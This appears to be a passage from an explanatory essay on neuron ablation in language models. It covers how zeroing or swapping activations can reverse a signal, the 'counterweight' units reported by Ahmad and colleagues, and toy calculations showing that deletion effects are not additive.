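Setting this neuron to zero doesn't remove its signal. On the true statement, it pushes the neuron far past the value that indicates a false one. On the false statement, it makes the neuron's signal four times as strong, so the "deletion" could improve the verdict. The toy model avoids this problem because an absent feature adds nothing to a neuron, so zero naturally represents absence.

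Replacing activations with a mean over many statements has a milder form of the same problem. Ahmad and colleagues point out that it removes the signal on average but not for each pair, and that pairs whose activations differ only slightly can receive very large doses. A single curve can therefore average over inputs on which the same replacement weakened, reversed or strengthened the signal.

### Later units that respond to the loss

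Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models with seven to nine billion parameters and found one or two neurons in each that had a large effect on the verdict. Replacing these core neurons' activations with those from the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and the wrong verdict by 52.7% to 56.6%. They concluded that the core neurons account for more than half of the effect.

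That share combines two effects, because a swap removes the core's signal and adds an equal signal for the wrong answer. Swapping everything in the network would therefore reverse the margin, a change of 200%. If the margin responds linearly, only removing the core's signal would reduce the margin by about 26% to 28% (a calculated figure). This is still a large effect for one or two neurons in a model with hundreds of thousands, and far from what an even code would produce, where every neuron matters equally.

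The researchers then measured how later units responded as they varied the dose. They had selected these units from the weights alone, looking for ones that promote or suppress words to do with truth or falsity. For doses between −1 and 1, a unit's contribution to the verdict approximately followed a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

E_r is how much the margin falls when unit r receives its activation from the partner statement, with the core at the same dose in both runs. The constant own_r comes from sources other than the core, and γ_r measures how strongly the unit responds to the core. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at the halfway doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Beyond a full swap, the response levelled off.

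Fifty-two of the units had negative slopes, which the paper calls counterweights. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B opposed the correct verdict by 2.1 logits in the intact model and supported it by 1.1 after a full swap of the core. Earlier work described such changes as self-repair, in which some units switch on to replace a missing component. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition is already present in the intact model and shrinks with the core's signal. The good fit to a straight line supports this view, since a unit that switched on only after damage should stay flat and then rise.

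The toy derivation does not include such units, and they break its additivity. Suppose that a core neuron sends a signal of 1 to the output and a later counterweight subtracts 0.3 times that signal. The intact output is 0.7. These are the calculated effects of deletion:

- Deleting the core changes the output from 0.7 to 0, because the counterweight has nothing left to subtract.
- Deleting the counterweight raises the output from 0.7 to 1.
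- Deleting both changes the output from 0.7 to 0, a loss of 0.7. The sum of the two separate changes is a loss of only 0.4.

If an experimenter deletes each of the two independently with probability p, the average output is

(1 − p) − 0.3(1 − p)²

The average signal is 94% of the intact output at p = 0.1 and 61% at p = 0.5, while the additive derivation gives 90% and 50% for any code. The curve therefore lies above the straight line, even though the example has no superposition, no spreading and no threshold. A later unit that instead adds 0.3 times the core's signal puts the curve below the line, leaving 44% of the output at p = 0.5.

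Deletion within a single layer is simpler. If the counterweight stays intact, its output shrinks in proportion to the core's signal, and the average output still falls in a straight line, though the slope can change. For example, if other layers contribute a constant 0.3 to the output and the intact total is 1, the average falls as 1 − 0.7p. A neuron's direct share of the signal then overstates the network's loss from deleting it. To use the earlier formulas, an experimenter would have to measure each neuron's total effect, including its effect through later units.

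Ahmad and colleagues also found that the effect of changing two neurons together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. They swapped Gemma's two core neurons separately and together and averaged the response over 12 later units that opposed the verdict in the intact model. The responses were 0.34 and 0.13 for the separate swaps and 0.43 for the joint one, slightly less than the sum of 0.47. When they pushed the activations twice as far, the joint response was 0.74 and the sum of the separate ones was 0.94. In Mistral-7B, the joint response exceeded the sum at both strengths. The paper's main text describes only this excess, which it attributes to the signal that the untouched core neuron still carries. Gemma's results don't fit that description, so summing the effects of single deletions may overestimate or underestimate the effect of a joint one.

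Normalisation, the division of activations by their overall size, played little part in these responses. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that it explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. Changing one or two neurons barely affects the overall size, but deleting a third of a layer could affect it much more, so the low figure may not apply there.

The balance between counterweights and reinforcing units is also uncertain. Only 16 of the 68 responsive units reinforced the core, but the researchers had selected all 68 for their connection to words about truth. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test on a different task followed the same linear rule, and all seven were counterweights. If counterweights are generally more common, random deletion across many layers should do less damage at first than the additive derivation predicts. A network with mostly reinforcing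 units would lose its signal faster.
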